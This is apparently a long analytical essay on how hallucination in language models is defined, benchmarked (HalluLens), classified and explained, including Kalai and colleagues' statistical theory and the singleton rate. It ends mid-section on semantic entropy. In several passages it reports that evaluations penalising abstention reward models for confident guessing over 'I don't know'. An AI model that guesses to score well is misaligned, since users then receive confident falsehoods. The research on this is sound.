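*HalluLens* defends the separation on the grounds that the two faults have different remedies. If a model abstains when it is uncertain, it will hallucinate less without gaining any knowledge. If developers supply newer documents, the model can give the current answer about the Olympics. A benchmark that mixes the two faults would not show which of them a change had fixed.

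### Three tests and their results

The benchmark has three tests of extrinsic hallucination. A program generates new questions for each evaluation so that models cannot have memorised them. Two of the tests use topics from Wikipedia, on the assumption that most advanced models were trained on it.

PreciseWikiQA consists of 5,000 questions with short answers, such as who relieved General MacArthur in April 1951. A model may answer or refuse, and refusal counts as a fault because the fact should be in its training data. If a model refuses a share *r* of the questions and gets a share *h* of its attempted answers wrong, then

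share correct = (1 − *r*)(1 − *h*) and share wrong = (1 − *r*)*h*.

LongWiki requires at least a paragraph on each of 250 topics. A language model splits each response into separate claims and checks them against passages from Wikipedia.

NonExistentRefusal consists of questions about things that don't exist. For one half, a program recombines real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines into new ones, such as "Penapis lusitanica". For the other half, language models generate fictional businesses, events and products, and the researchers confirm by web search that none exist. Here refusal is correct, and the score is the share of invented names that the model treats as real.

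The table gives percentages for six of the thirteen models, all of them from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Refused (short questions) | Wrong when answered | Correct overall | Long-answer claims supported | Invented names accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 48.4 | 8.7 | 45.4 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 56.9 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 52.4 | 40.8 |
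| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7 | 56.2 | 19.0 | 57.0 | 36.9 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 45.2 | 52.6 | 71.0 | 42.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8 | 81.2 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 86.4 |

The ranking depends heavily on whether errors are counted as a share of attempted answers or of all questions. Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest error rate among the answers it attempted. But Llama 3.1 8B gave wrong answers to a smaller share of all questions, about 8% against 12% for the 405B model, because it refused so often. GPT-4o answered the most questions correctly but also gave wrong answers to about 43% of all questions.

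GPT-4o did best on both tests of learned facts, yet it accepted 66% of the recombined names and 19% of the invented businesses, events and products. A model can apparently know many facts and still fail to detect that one is missing. Across the thirteen models, those that refused more of the genuine questions also tended to reject more of the invented names (the rank correlation, calculated from the published rates, is about 0.82). The test of invented names may therefore measure a general readiness to abstain as much as any ability to tell real things from invented ones. *HalluLens* attributes the errors to two sources, modelling errors where the training data contain the answer and knowledge gaps where they don't.

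The researchers also looked at whether models made more errors on rare content, using the number and closeness of links to a Wikipedia page as a rough guide to how often its content appears in training text. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet made more errors on the less connected pages. The error rate of Llama 3.1 405B stayed fairly steady, though the Llama and Claude models refused more often on the hardest pages.

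### Wikipedia in place of the corpus

These tests apply the definition indirectly, by comparing answers with Wikipedia, because outsiders can rarely inspect the text that a commercial model was trained on. Suppose a model answers that the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2021 because several web pages in its training data gave that year. Under the definition, this isn't a hallucination, since part of the corpus supports the answer. PreciseWikiQA would still score it as one because it disagrees with Wikipedia.

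In practice, PreciseWikiQA tests a model on facts it has very probably met in training, and counts refusals separately. This usefully filters out most questions that the model could not have answered from its training, but a wrong answer might still be a falsehood it learned there. The invented names come closer to the definition, because a name that a web search cannot find is unlikely to appear in the training data, though searching today's web does not check that data directly.

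Access to the corpus would not settle every case, because web pages contradict each other. If one page gives 2019 and another gives 2021, each answer has some support in the data. A rule that counts only unsupported answers as hallucinations would therefore exempt many popular errors. A stricter rule could require most pages to agree, but someone would have to decide how to count copies of the same page, and popular misconceptions would still pass.

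*HalluLens* differs from Huang and colleagues mainly on learned falsehoods. Huang and colleagues describe a model that credits Thomas Edison with inventing the light bulb because its training data often repeat the claim. They call this an imitative falsehood and count it as a hallucination. *HalluLens* does not, and for the same reason it classifies TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat human misconceptions, as a measure of factuality only.

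The exemption makes no difference to someone who relies on the answer, because a false statement about Edison misleads them wherever the model learned it. It is more useful for studying causes. The Edison error follows directly from next-token training on text that repeats the claim, but the description of Storyhouse needs some further explanation because there was no such text to repeat. The training-data standard captures this real difference, although the available tests can only approximate the standard.

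### Leaving the standard open

Liu and colleagues try to bring these definitions under one formula by making the standard a variable. An evaluator first states a reference world *W*, which might be an article, a database, the real world or the current state of a web page. The evaluator also states how much of *W* the model can see and adopts a conflict policy *P*. A truth function *T* then labels each claim *c* in the response to an input *x* as true, false or unknown. The response hallucinates if, for at least one claim,

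*T*<sub>W,P</sub>(*x*, *c*) = false.

In one of their examples, a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A model is asked where Holmes lives and replies that he is fictional and has no real address. This reply is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage, but correct if it is the real world. The formula requires the evaluator to state which reference world they chose, which many benchmarks leave unstated.

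It doesn't cover every older definition as well as Liu and colleagues suggest. If the reference world is the original Ebola article, which doesn't mention Merck or Marburg virus, the claims about them are unknown rather than hallucinated. Yet Maynez and colleagues would count both as hallucinations. Baseless information, the most common kind of error in the RAGTruth collection, would also largely stop being counted as hallucination.

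An evaluator can avoid this by treating whatever the article leaves out as false. Liu and colleagues do something similar for web pages. They assume the listed buttons are the only ones that exist, so an agent that clicks a missing "Submit" button has hallucinated it. This rule is artificial for a news article, because it makes "Merck makes the vaccine" false just because the article doesn't say so. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that unknown claims may need separate rules.

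All the definitions so far also judge only what an output contains. A summary of a medical report could leave out a dangerous side effect even though every sentence in it was supported and true. Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, considers hallucination and omission together and proposes a classification based on logic. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, objects to the yes-or-no form of most definitions. If a summary of a doctor's consultation wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting, the error could lead to the wrong treatment, while the same error about the patient's wife probably would not. Both errors are false and unsupported, so any table like the one above would put them in the same cell.

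Researchers also disagree about whether a hallucination has to be confident. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, which excludes responses in which the model says it doesn't know. By its count, only 35% of recent papers on hallucination define the term that way. The difference matters for hedged answers. In *HalluLens*, a Claude model described a non-existent plant as native to Mexico, then added that this was all it could confidently provide. The benchmark checks for any sign that the model treats the plant as real, but applying a definition based on confidence would first require deciding how confident the answer was.

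Liu and colleagues go further and define hallucination partly by its cause. They want the term to cover only errors that stem from a wrong internal picture of the world, and not "incentive or reward errors", in which training or prompting produces a confident answer despite the model's uncertainty. Their formula can't distinguish the two kinds of error, because it depends only on the claims in the output, and "2021" is equally false whether the model had learned the wrong year or was guessing. The restriction would also make it true by definition that a flawed reward never causes hallucination, which experiments should be able to test.

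## What it would mean for different errors to share a mechanism

An error can have several true causal explanations. For example, people who study different aspects of the model could explain at four levels why it wrongly answered "2021" to the closed-book question about the Ebola vaccine.

| Level | A possible account of the answer "2021" |
| --- | --- |
| Statistics of learning | The training text mentioned the date too rarely for the model to learn it |
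| Incentives of training and selection | Developers' tests gave no credit for "I don't know", so training favoured a guess |
| Computation inside the model | The components that recall facts about the vaccine contributed little, so the model wrote a year that merely fits the sentence |
| Form of the output | The answer is fluent and false, and there is no source for it to contradict |

The statistics of learning concern what any learner could extract from the training text. Incentives concern which outputs earn high scores and which models developers then release. The form of the output is something to explain rather than a cause, but the table includes it because researchers usually group errors by form and then look for a shared cause.

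Explanations at different levels can both be true. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reviews several proposed explanations. One is a statistical lower bound on how often a model must hallucinate about certain classes of facts if it is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. Another is an analysis of how a model's internal states change as it works. The bound could hold however those states change.

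### Alike at one level and different at another

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) examined false answers to fill-in-the-blank questions about facts. The errors all had the same form, a false claim about the world in a closed-book task, but when the researchers looked for the components that had departed from their normal behaviour, they found two mechanisms. The two groups of errors also differed in ways that could be measured from outside the model: how strongly the model associated the subject of the question with the answer, how well the answer withstood disturbances to the input, and how uncertain the model was. So even errors in a category as narrow as "wrong answer to a factual question" can come from two different computations.

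Errors can also differ in form and still have a common cause. One user might ask a model for an obscure chemist's birthday, and another might supply restaurant reviews that don't mention closing time and ask when the restaurant closes. If the model makes up an answer both times, the birthday is a false world claim and the closing time is an unsupported addition. To abstain, the model would have to detect a gap in its memory in the first case and a gap in the supplied text in the second, which could well involve different computations.

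But the birthday and the closing time could have a common cause in training even if the model produced them in unrelated ways. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most evaluations penalise uncertain responses, so a model that guesses when unsure scores better than one that abstains. If this is right, the same incentive could favour both guesses.

### The argument from heterogeneity

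The variety of errors under one name suggests an argument against any account that relies on a single mechanism.

1. The label "hallucination" groups outputs by their relation to a standard, such as a source or the facts.
2. Outputs with the same relation to a standard can have different causes.
3. An account with one mechanism needs a cause common to all the outputs it covers.
4. So the label, as it stands, cannot support an account with one mechanism.

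Published definitions support the claim about the label. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) defines hallucination as content that is nonfactual, nonsensical or unfaithful to the source, regardless of how the model produced it. The two mechanisms behind false factual answers support the claim about different causes.

If outputs with the same relation can have different causes, anyone who proposes a single mechanism needs more evidence than the shared label. The outputs could still have a common cause, but ruling that out would require the stronger premise that the outputs do have different causes at the level the account is about.

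Several causes can contribute to one mechanism. A house fire needs fuel, oxygen and a source of ignition, but all three are part of the same process of combustion. *HIDE and Seek* (2025) concludes from earlier research that hallucinations arise from interactions among data, architecture and inference, and not from a single source. That conclusion does not rule out a shared mechanism.

Each premise also faces an objection of its own.

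A defender of a single mechanism can replace the broad label with a narrower one. Kalai and colleagues do this when they use "hallucination" for plausible but incorrect statements, which they trace to errors in classifying statements as true or false. This label excludes the true sentence about Merck and the true answer about Google's founding that contradicted its passage, so evidence for their account doesn't apply to those errors. Errors under a narrower label may still come from different computations, since false answers have two mechanisms behind them. Including the cause in the definition would guarantee a shared mechanism, but only by stipulation. Liu and colleagues' exclusion of reward errors has this drawback.

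The history of medicine offers an objection to the premise about different causes. Doctors have often defined a disease by its symptoms and found a single cause later. *The third wave of biological psychiatry* cites progressive paralysis in syphilis as a disorder whose typical symptoms arise from one underlying cause. Errors grouped by their relation to a standard might also turn out to share one cause. However, the article adds that this model does not fit most chronic diseases, including atherosclerosis and hypertension. The medical precedent therefore shows only that finding a single cause is possible.

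The analogy is also weaker than it looks, because a symptom is a condition of the patient, whereas whether an output meets a standard depends partly on things outside the model. The answer about the Tokyo Olympics went out of date though the models that gave it had not changed, and altering the date in the Ebola article makes "2021" a faithful answer instead of a contradiction. Since these labels can change while the model's processing stays the same, they are a poor guide to that processing.

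Requiring errors with a common cause to involve the same parts seems too strict. Philosophers describe some categories by function, meaning the contribution something makes to an end, and *functional kinds in the special sciences* (2020) explains how different lower-level structures can perform the same function. For example, a mousetrap can use a spring or glue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes that a very simple model can capture something fundamental about a broad class of mechanisms that have no parts or activities in common. A statistical account of hallucination could be such a model, because it might apply to any learner with the same kind of data, whatever its components.

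This objection seems right, so "a common cause" has to mean a common cause at the level of the account. But an account can also be too abstract. Every hallucination occurs because the model gave unsupported words enough probability to write them, but this doesn't explain hallucinations, since a model also writes correct sentences because it gave their words enough probability. A useful abstract account has to predict which errors will become more or less common when something changes.

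### When to split a category and when to lump

In the philosophy of science, the best-known account of categories with blurred edges is Richard Boyd's. *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (Boyd, 1991) argues against Ian Hacking, who held that what puts things into a loose family is "not nature but people in concert". Boyd replied that scientists use such categories to explain and predict, and that a category can serve these purposes only if the causal structure of the world determines what belongs in it. On the resulting view, a kind consists of a cluster of properties that regularly occur together and a mechanism that explains why they do.

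Boyd finds a difficulty in John Locke's work. If people define a substance arbitrarily, they have no reason to expect new samples to behave like the ones they have examined. The same problem arises if people group errors arbitrarily. Suppose a program detects invented birthdays reliably, and a hospital wants to use it to find contradictions in summaries of medical records. The shared name "hallucination" gives the hospital no reason to trust the program with this task, but a shared mechanism might.

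If mechanisms define kinds, discoveries about mechanisms should change how we classify things. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, give two examples from psychiatry. On this view, psychiatrists should split schizophrenia into two disorders if it turned out to rest on two kinds of mechanism, and combine major and minor depression if both turned out to rest on the same kind.

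Craver argued in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) that applying the rule requires some human choices. Someone has to decide where one mechanism ends and another begins, and when two mechanisms count as the same type. A detailed enough description makes every mechanism unique, while a schematic enough one makes very different mechanisms look alike.

Onishi and Serpico also report Craver's point that causes and symptoms don't always match one to one. In late syphilis, one original cause can lead to different mechanisms in the body and so to different clusters of symptoms. Someone trying to prevent the disease has reason to treat it as one thing, but a doctor treating the damage may need to distinguish several. Likewise, a developer deciding how to score "I don't know" could put the invented birthday and the invented closing time in one category, while an engineer trying to detect them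 from the model's internal activity might have to separate them.

The question of whether hallucinations share a mechanism has no definite answer until someone specifies a level and a purpose. Once they do, for example by asking whether a particular incentive raises the rates of two kinds of error, the answer depends on the models and not on anyone's preferences.

There may also be a middle position between one mechanism and many unrelated ones. *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* (2011) proposes that a disorder is a fuzzy category sustained by mutually reinforcing mechanisms at several levels. Hallucination could be similar if, for example, gaps in the training data gave a model occasions to guess and later training rewarded the guesses.

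A lack of any common mechanism would also not be a reason to abandon the word "hallucination". Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, object that Boyd's theory neglects many kinds that scientists use. Onishi and Serpico cite another critic, Matthew Slater, who doubts that such causal mechanisms hold together the properties of elementary particles or chemical species. "Hallucination" can remain a useful warning to readers even if it is a poor category for explaining errors.

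### Four tests for a common cause

A mechanism normally has more than one effect. According to de Canson's *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, the mechanism of a disease explains why its symptoms, biological signature, response to treatment and prognosis tend to go together. Errors that share a mechanism should therefore resemble each other in ways that their definition doesn't already require. Four such resemblances can be tested experimentally.

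If different errors share a mechanism, the same signals should detect them. Researchers can train a detector on one kind of error, such as false answers from memory, and test it on another, such as statements that contradict an article the model was given. They usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that the detector scores a random error above a random correct output (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A high AUROC on both kinds suggests that the errors have something in common, but this might be a superficial feature such as unusual wording. A low AUROC on the second kind doesn't rule out a shared mechanism, since the detector may have learned peculiarities of its training examples.

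If different errors share a mechanism, the same internal parts should produce them. Researchers can test this by disabling or altering components of a language model and seeing whether invented answers and contradictions change together or separately. The test follows a famous case in neuroscience, which *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (Craver, 2004) analyses. Surgeons treated a patient known as H. M. for severe epilepsy by removing the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. Afterwards he could no longer retain new facts and events, but he could still learn new skills. Researchers inferred from his case and from animal studies that the two sorts of memory depend on distinct mechanisms, and that "memory" therefore covers more than one kind of thing.

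Craver points out that this inference can fail. A surgeon can damage one kidney without harming the other, but both filter blood in the same way, so separate locations don't imply different kinds of mechanism. He also cites David Plaut's argument that researchers can disrupt two categories of memory independently even when a single neural network underlies both. Craver would split a category only if the two phenomena also differ in their origins or in their relations to their surroundings. Finding that errors change together can also mislead, because disabling a component that all of a model's output depends on will change every kind of error along with the correct answers.

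If different errors share a mechanism, the same interventions should change them. Suppose developers start giving models credit for abstaining, and both invented birthdays and invented closing times become rarer. That would be evidence that the two errors share a cause at the level of incentives, though they could still depend on different components. However, an intervention can also reduce errors without acting on what caused them. More frequent refusals, for instance, reduce mistakes of every kind.

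Their rates should move together across systems. Let *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ be the rates of two kinds of error in model *i*, and let *c*ᵢ be the strength of a suspected common cause. In the simplest case,

*a*ᵢ = α*c*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ = β*c*ᵢ + *v*ᵢ,

where α and β measure how strongly the cause affects each error, and *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ stand for all other influences. If those influences are independent of the cause and of each other, then

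Cov(*a*, *b*) = αβ Var(*c*).

The covariance on the left is positive when models with more of one error tend to have more of the other. The equation doesn't identify *c*, which could be general ability, since a more capable model may recall more facts and also read more carefully. A real common cause could also exist without producing a correlation. If no developer gives credit for abstaining, the strength of that incentive hardly varies between models, so Var(*c*) is close to zero and the two error rates need not be correlated. To detect such a cause, someone would have to change the incentive in one model and compare that model with an otherwise identical one.

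## One statistical account: hallucination as failed classification

In one statistical theory, many different errors have a single cause. Kalai and colleagues circulated the theory in 2025, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that writing a correct text is at least as hard as recognising one, so a model that cannot tell true statements from plausible false ones will write some of the false ones. Most of their mathematics concerns pre-training, while their argument about tests that penalise abstaining concerns what happens afterwards.

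The theory avoids the disputes about definitions because whoever applies it decides which outputs count as errors, and the central proof works for any choice.

### From writing to sorting

Kalai and colleagues divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, *V*, and errors, *E*. The training text comes from a distribution *p*, and the trained model has learned a distribution p̂. They assume that *p* gives errors zero probability, so falsehoods in the training text cannot explain the result. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that p̂ gives to *E*.

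Is-It-Valid is a test in which each item must be labeled as valid or not. Half of the items are valid texts drawn from *p*, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random from *E*. Any language model can be used for this test, because it assigns a probability p̂(*x*) to every text *x*. It labels *x* valid if p̂(*x*) is greater than 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors in *E*. The share of items that the model labels wrongly is err_iiv.

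Theorem 1 connects the two rates. For any error-free *p* and any model p̂,

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term is δ = |p̂(*T*) − *p*(*T*)|, where *T* is the set of texts that the model labels valid. So δ is the difference between how often the model writes such texts and how often they occur in the training distribution.

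The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. Errors make up half the test, in equal proportions, so each error accounts for 1/(2|*E*|) of the items. The model accepts an error only if its probability under p̂ is more than 1/|*E*|, so the model writes each error it accepts more than twice as often as that error appears in the test.

The model may also wrongly reject some valid texts. If these have a total probability of *q* under *p*, they make up *q*/2 of the test. When δ is small, the model also gives a total probability of about *q* to the texts it rejects. Hardly any of that can go to valid texts, since each rejected valid text gets at most 1/|*E*| and all of them together get at most |*V*|/|*E*|. The rest goes to errors, so the error rate is again about twice the misclassified share.

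A question about one person's birthday illustrates the theorem. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong, and the two valid responses are the correct date and "I don't know". Suppose the training distribution always gives the correct date, but the model has no information and assigns each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. It misclassifies only the correct date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. The set *T* is empty and δ is zero. The theorem then requires an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

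### What calibration adds

A model that always answers "I don't know" never makes an error, even if it would be bad at recalling dates. This is consistent with the theorem because δ is large for such a model whenever the training text usually gives an answer. The theorem therefore gives a useful bound only for models that are at least roughly calibrated in this sense.

Pre-training tends to make δ small. If the model produced the texts in *T* too often or too rarely, scaling all their probabilities up or down together would lower the training loss. If the model is flexible enough to allow that correction, training should already have made it by the time it reaches a minimum. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, since even a model that spreads its probability evenly over all texts satisfies it.

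Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have only been pre-trained. They describe a system that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and declines everything else. This system wouldn't hallucinate or be calibrated. In a talk on this work, Vempala said that later training could in principle eliminate the errors.

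Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model can avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They used an earlier version of the theory, from Kalai and Vempala (2024), which has no prompts. This version assumes that true statements are rare and that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone doesn't remove the problem.

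On this account, the underlying cause of hallucination is going beyond the data, and calibration matters because it forces a model to do so when the data are incomplete. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption fails for arithmetic, where rules determine which sums are true, so the calculator in the example produces only correct sums, including ones nobody has written down before.

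### Birthdays and the singleton rate

Theorem 2 extends the inequality to prompts. Each prompt *c* has its own sets of valid responses *V*_c and errors *E*_c, and the inequality keeps its form, with the size of the largest *V*_c divided by the size of the smallest *E*_c. Theorem 3 applies this inequality to arbitrary facts (birthdays are the standard example), where the answer to one question doesn't help answer any other.

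The important quantity is the singleton rate, sr. Among *N* training examples, count the questions that get an answer exactly once, ignoring any "I don't know", and divide by *N*. With a probability of at least 99%, any learning algorithm then produces a model with

err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

The singleton rate appears here because it estimates how much is missing from the data. If a naturalist records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. This is the Good–Turing estimate. For birthdays, it estimates how often a new question will be about someone whose birthday wasn't in the training data.

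No algorithm can do better than chance on those unseen questions. The training data contain nothing about an unseen person's birthday, so the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats the true date as if it were drawn after training. Whatever labels the model gives to the dates, it will then be wrong on average on half of the test items for that person. Theorem 2 doubles that error rate, which gives the whole missing share.

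Kalai and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The exact formula gives a slightly smaller lower limit, and a much smaller one when there is little data. The supplement also describes a calibrated algorithm whose error rate has an upper limit close to the singleton rate. The table gives both limits for a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and a δ of zero.

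| Training examples | Lower limit for any algorithm | Upper limit for the algorithm in the supplement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | None | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |

So for large collections of truly arbitrary facts, the singleton rate is close to the best error rate that a calibrated model can achieve.

The errors need not fall on the singletons. The algorithm in the supplement memorises every birthday in its training data, including those that appear only once, and makes mistakes only on people who don't appear there. Real models may well forget facts that appear once, but the theorem doesn't describe that additional source of error.

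The theorem also shows why adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough. Suppose the text gives a date for 80% of birthday questions and "I don't know" for the rest. The algorithm learns to reproduce those proportions, so when asked about an unseen person, it guesses a date 80% of the time even though it should always decline.

### Errors with a pattern the model cannot use

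Some errors persist even though the data contain a clear pattern. Kalai and colleagues attribute these to a poor model, which either cannot represent the pattern or has not learned it. Let opt(*G*) be the lowest error rate on the sorting test that any model in a family *G* can reach. If opt(*G*) is high, every model in the family has a high err_iiv, and Theorem 2 implies that they all have a high error rate.

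Theorem 4 covers questions with exactly one valid response and no option to abstain. If each question has at least *C* possible responses, then

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/*C*) · opt(*G*),

with no term for calibration. The example is the trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. Asked to complete a sentence about someone who was "completely out of" either "her mind" or "his mind", it cannot look back far enough to see whether the sentence began with "She" or "He". With two responses, and with opt(*G*) at one half, at least half of its completions must be wrong.

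Letter counting is a more recent example. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large model from 2024, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume in their preprint, V3's errors cannot have come from a lack of data.

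The theory has more trouble explaining invented references. An article's title tends to appear on its author's personal page, in a CV and in other articles' reference lists, so the singleton rate for references should be low. Yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues reply that the singleton rate sets only a lower limit on errors, and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That is plausible, but it is an explanation after the fact. One can always blame a poor model when errors are common despite a low singleton rate, so the theory needs an independent measure of how poor the model is before it can explain such cases.

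The preprint lists further causes. Some questions are too hard to compute, such as decrypting a message without the key. Others are unlike anything in the training data, or only look familiar, such as whether a pound of feathers weighs more than a pound of lead. The preprint also includes falsehoods copied from the training text, but does not treat them formally.

### Tests of the singleton relation

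Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the singleton rate directly. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 statements each. The statements listed film facts such as an actor, a director and a year. Each model then generated 10,000 statements. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

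The direction of the effect agrees with the theory, but its size is less informative. An error rate of 50% at a singleton rate of 100% is consistent with the lower limit only because the limit subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns found that the exact coefficients varied a lot between models and data, and they used the inequality as a guide rather than checking it strictly. A bigram model can also mix details from two real films, for example by following an actor in *Dune* with a director who never made it. Such errors come from a poor model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of missing facts.

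They then fine-tuned four small Transformer models on invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower singleton rates again went with fewer false statements. They also tested the calibration term by repeating a few training examples many times, which made the models overconfident about them. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40%. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8 to 10%. So worse calibration can reduce hallucination, as the theory allows, but whether it does depends on something else about the models.

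Kalai and colleagues cite this work as largely corroborating the relationship. It isn't a fully independent check, since the published article lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, the initials and affiliations of Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala. A more important limitation is that the work involves small models and synthetic facts.

Evidence from larger models is thinner and less favourable. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested how often models such as GPT-5.2 invent codes when asked to match medical terms to a standard catalogue. It found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a concept is and how often models invented a code for it. But the frequencies came from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, and nobody knows how well these reflect the models' training text. The models had also been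 through much more than pre-training. The result therefore counts against frequency as a practical predictor of hallucination in finished products, but it doesn't refute a theorem about base models.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In chemistry, known compounds make some untested formulas much more plausible than others. The researchers call the plausible candidates a frontier and suppose that each has a probability between α and β of being true. The expected number of true discoveries per false claim on the frontier then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has an even chance of being true, a model makes, on average, one discovery for each hallucination.

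They trained models on materials data and on gene-regulation data with different singleton rates. Models trained at higher rates made more correct predictions of results that became known only later. They didn't measure hallucination, so the experiment doesn't test Theorem 3. But it suggests that a high singleton rate leads models to go beyond their data, and that the subject then determines how many of the new statements are false. For example, a guess at Mr Juncker's first name based on an article about European politics will be right much more often than a guess at a birthday, which is right once in 365 times.

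### Which kinds of error the theory explains

The theory applies most clearly to false claims about arbitrary facts in the world. It also covers extrinsic errors, in the sense of statements that the training data don't support. According to the preprint, if the training data contain only valid text, they cannot support a false statement, so the same lower limit applies. Learned falsehoods, such as the claim that Edison invented the light bulb, fall outside the theorems, which assume error-free data.

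This account does not fit unsupported additions neatly. Its theorems require that the training distribution contain no errors. If every addition to an article counts as an error, including the true sentence about Merck, this requirement rules out data such as XSum, where the journalists' own summaries often make additions. A failure of classification isn't needed to explain why a model trained on those summaries also makes additions.

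Contradictions of a source fall under Theorem 2 formally, since a response can be valid for one prompt and an error for another. Kalai and colleagues don't work through a case with an article, so applying the theorem to one is an inference from their result. Suppose an article gives 2019 as the year in which the FDA approved the Ebola vaccine, there are 50 candidate years, and only 2019 counts as valid. A model assigns a probability of one half to 2019 and one half to 2021. On the sorting test it accepts both years and correctly rejects the other 48. Its only mistake is 2021, which makes up 1/98 of the test. Since δ is zero, the theorem gives

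err ≥ 2/98 − 1/49 − 0 = 0.

The model is wrong half the time, yet the theorem sets no lower limit on its error rate. A high limit requires the model to misjudge a large part of the test. Every model must do so for an unseen birthday, because nothing distinguishes the true date from the others. When the prompt includes an article that contains the correct answer, a competent reader can rule out nearly every alternative, but one tempting wrong answer is still enough to cause a contradiction.

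Letter counting shows that the limit isn't always weak when the prompt contains the answer. Kalai and colleagues class a wrong count as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the word the user typed. A person can check the count, but a model that sees only tokens may not be able to. The theorem can therefore explain contradictions when the model can't read the source properly, but it explains much less when a model that can read the source still gives the wrong answer.

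Some of those errors have a competing explanation. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* analyses cases where the prompt supports one answer but the model gives another that was more frequent in pre-training. If someone changes the year in the Ebola article to 2021, a model might still answer "2019" because that date appeared so often in its training data. Under this explanation, repeating a fact more often in training makes the error more likely, whereas under Theorem 3 it makes errors rarer. These two kinds of hallucination are therefore unlikely to have the same statistical cause.

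### Whether it unifies too much

Theorem 1 doesn't depend on any notion of truth. Its proof would still hold if the set *E* contained misspelled greetings, such as "Greatings", or unbalanced brackets. One can therefore object that the theory unifies the errors of generative models in general and isn't specifically about hallucination.

Kalai and colleagues accept that their theory is general and present this as a strength, because the theory also predicts which errors persist. Spelling follows regular patterns found throughout the training text, so a good model classifies spellings almost perfectly and rarely misspells words. Birthdays follow no pattern, so errors remain however good the model is. In a plain-language account for OpenAI, they also write that large pretrained models seldom misspell words or leave a bracket unclosed, but do get arbitrary facts wrong.

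This is a good answer to the charge that the theory is empty. For arbitrary facts, the theory even predicts an error rate. But the prediction depends on why classification fails, and the reasons differ between kinds of error. Repeating a person's birthday in the training text should help a model recall it, and spelling out a word letter by letter fixes the letter count, but neither should help with the other task. If errors with a common cause should respond to the same interventions, these two errors have different causes, even though the same inequality applies to both.

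## Whether the kinds are detected by the same signals and found in the same systems

One way to test for a common cause is to check whether the same signals detect different errors, which researchers can do with models that are already trained.

Most of the signals researchers have tried measure uncertainty. The idea behind them is that a model without a clear answer will spread its probability over several candidates, and that this spread will show in its output or internal activity.

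### Two signals of uncertainty

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. A program puts the same question to the model several times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. It then groups the answers that mean the same thing, so "2019" and "It was in 2019" go together. If a share *p*ₖ of the answers falls into group *k*, the entropy is

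H = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ.

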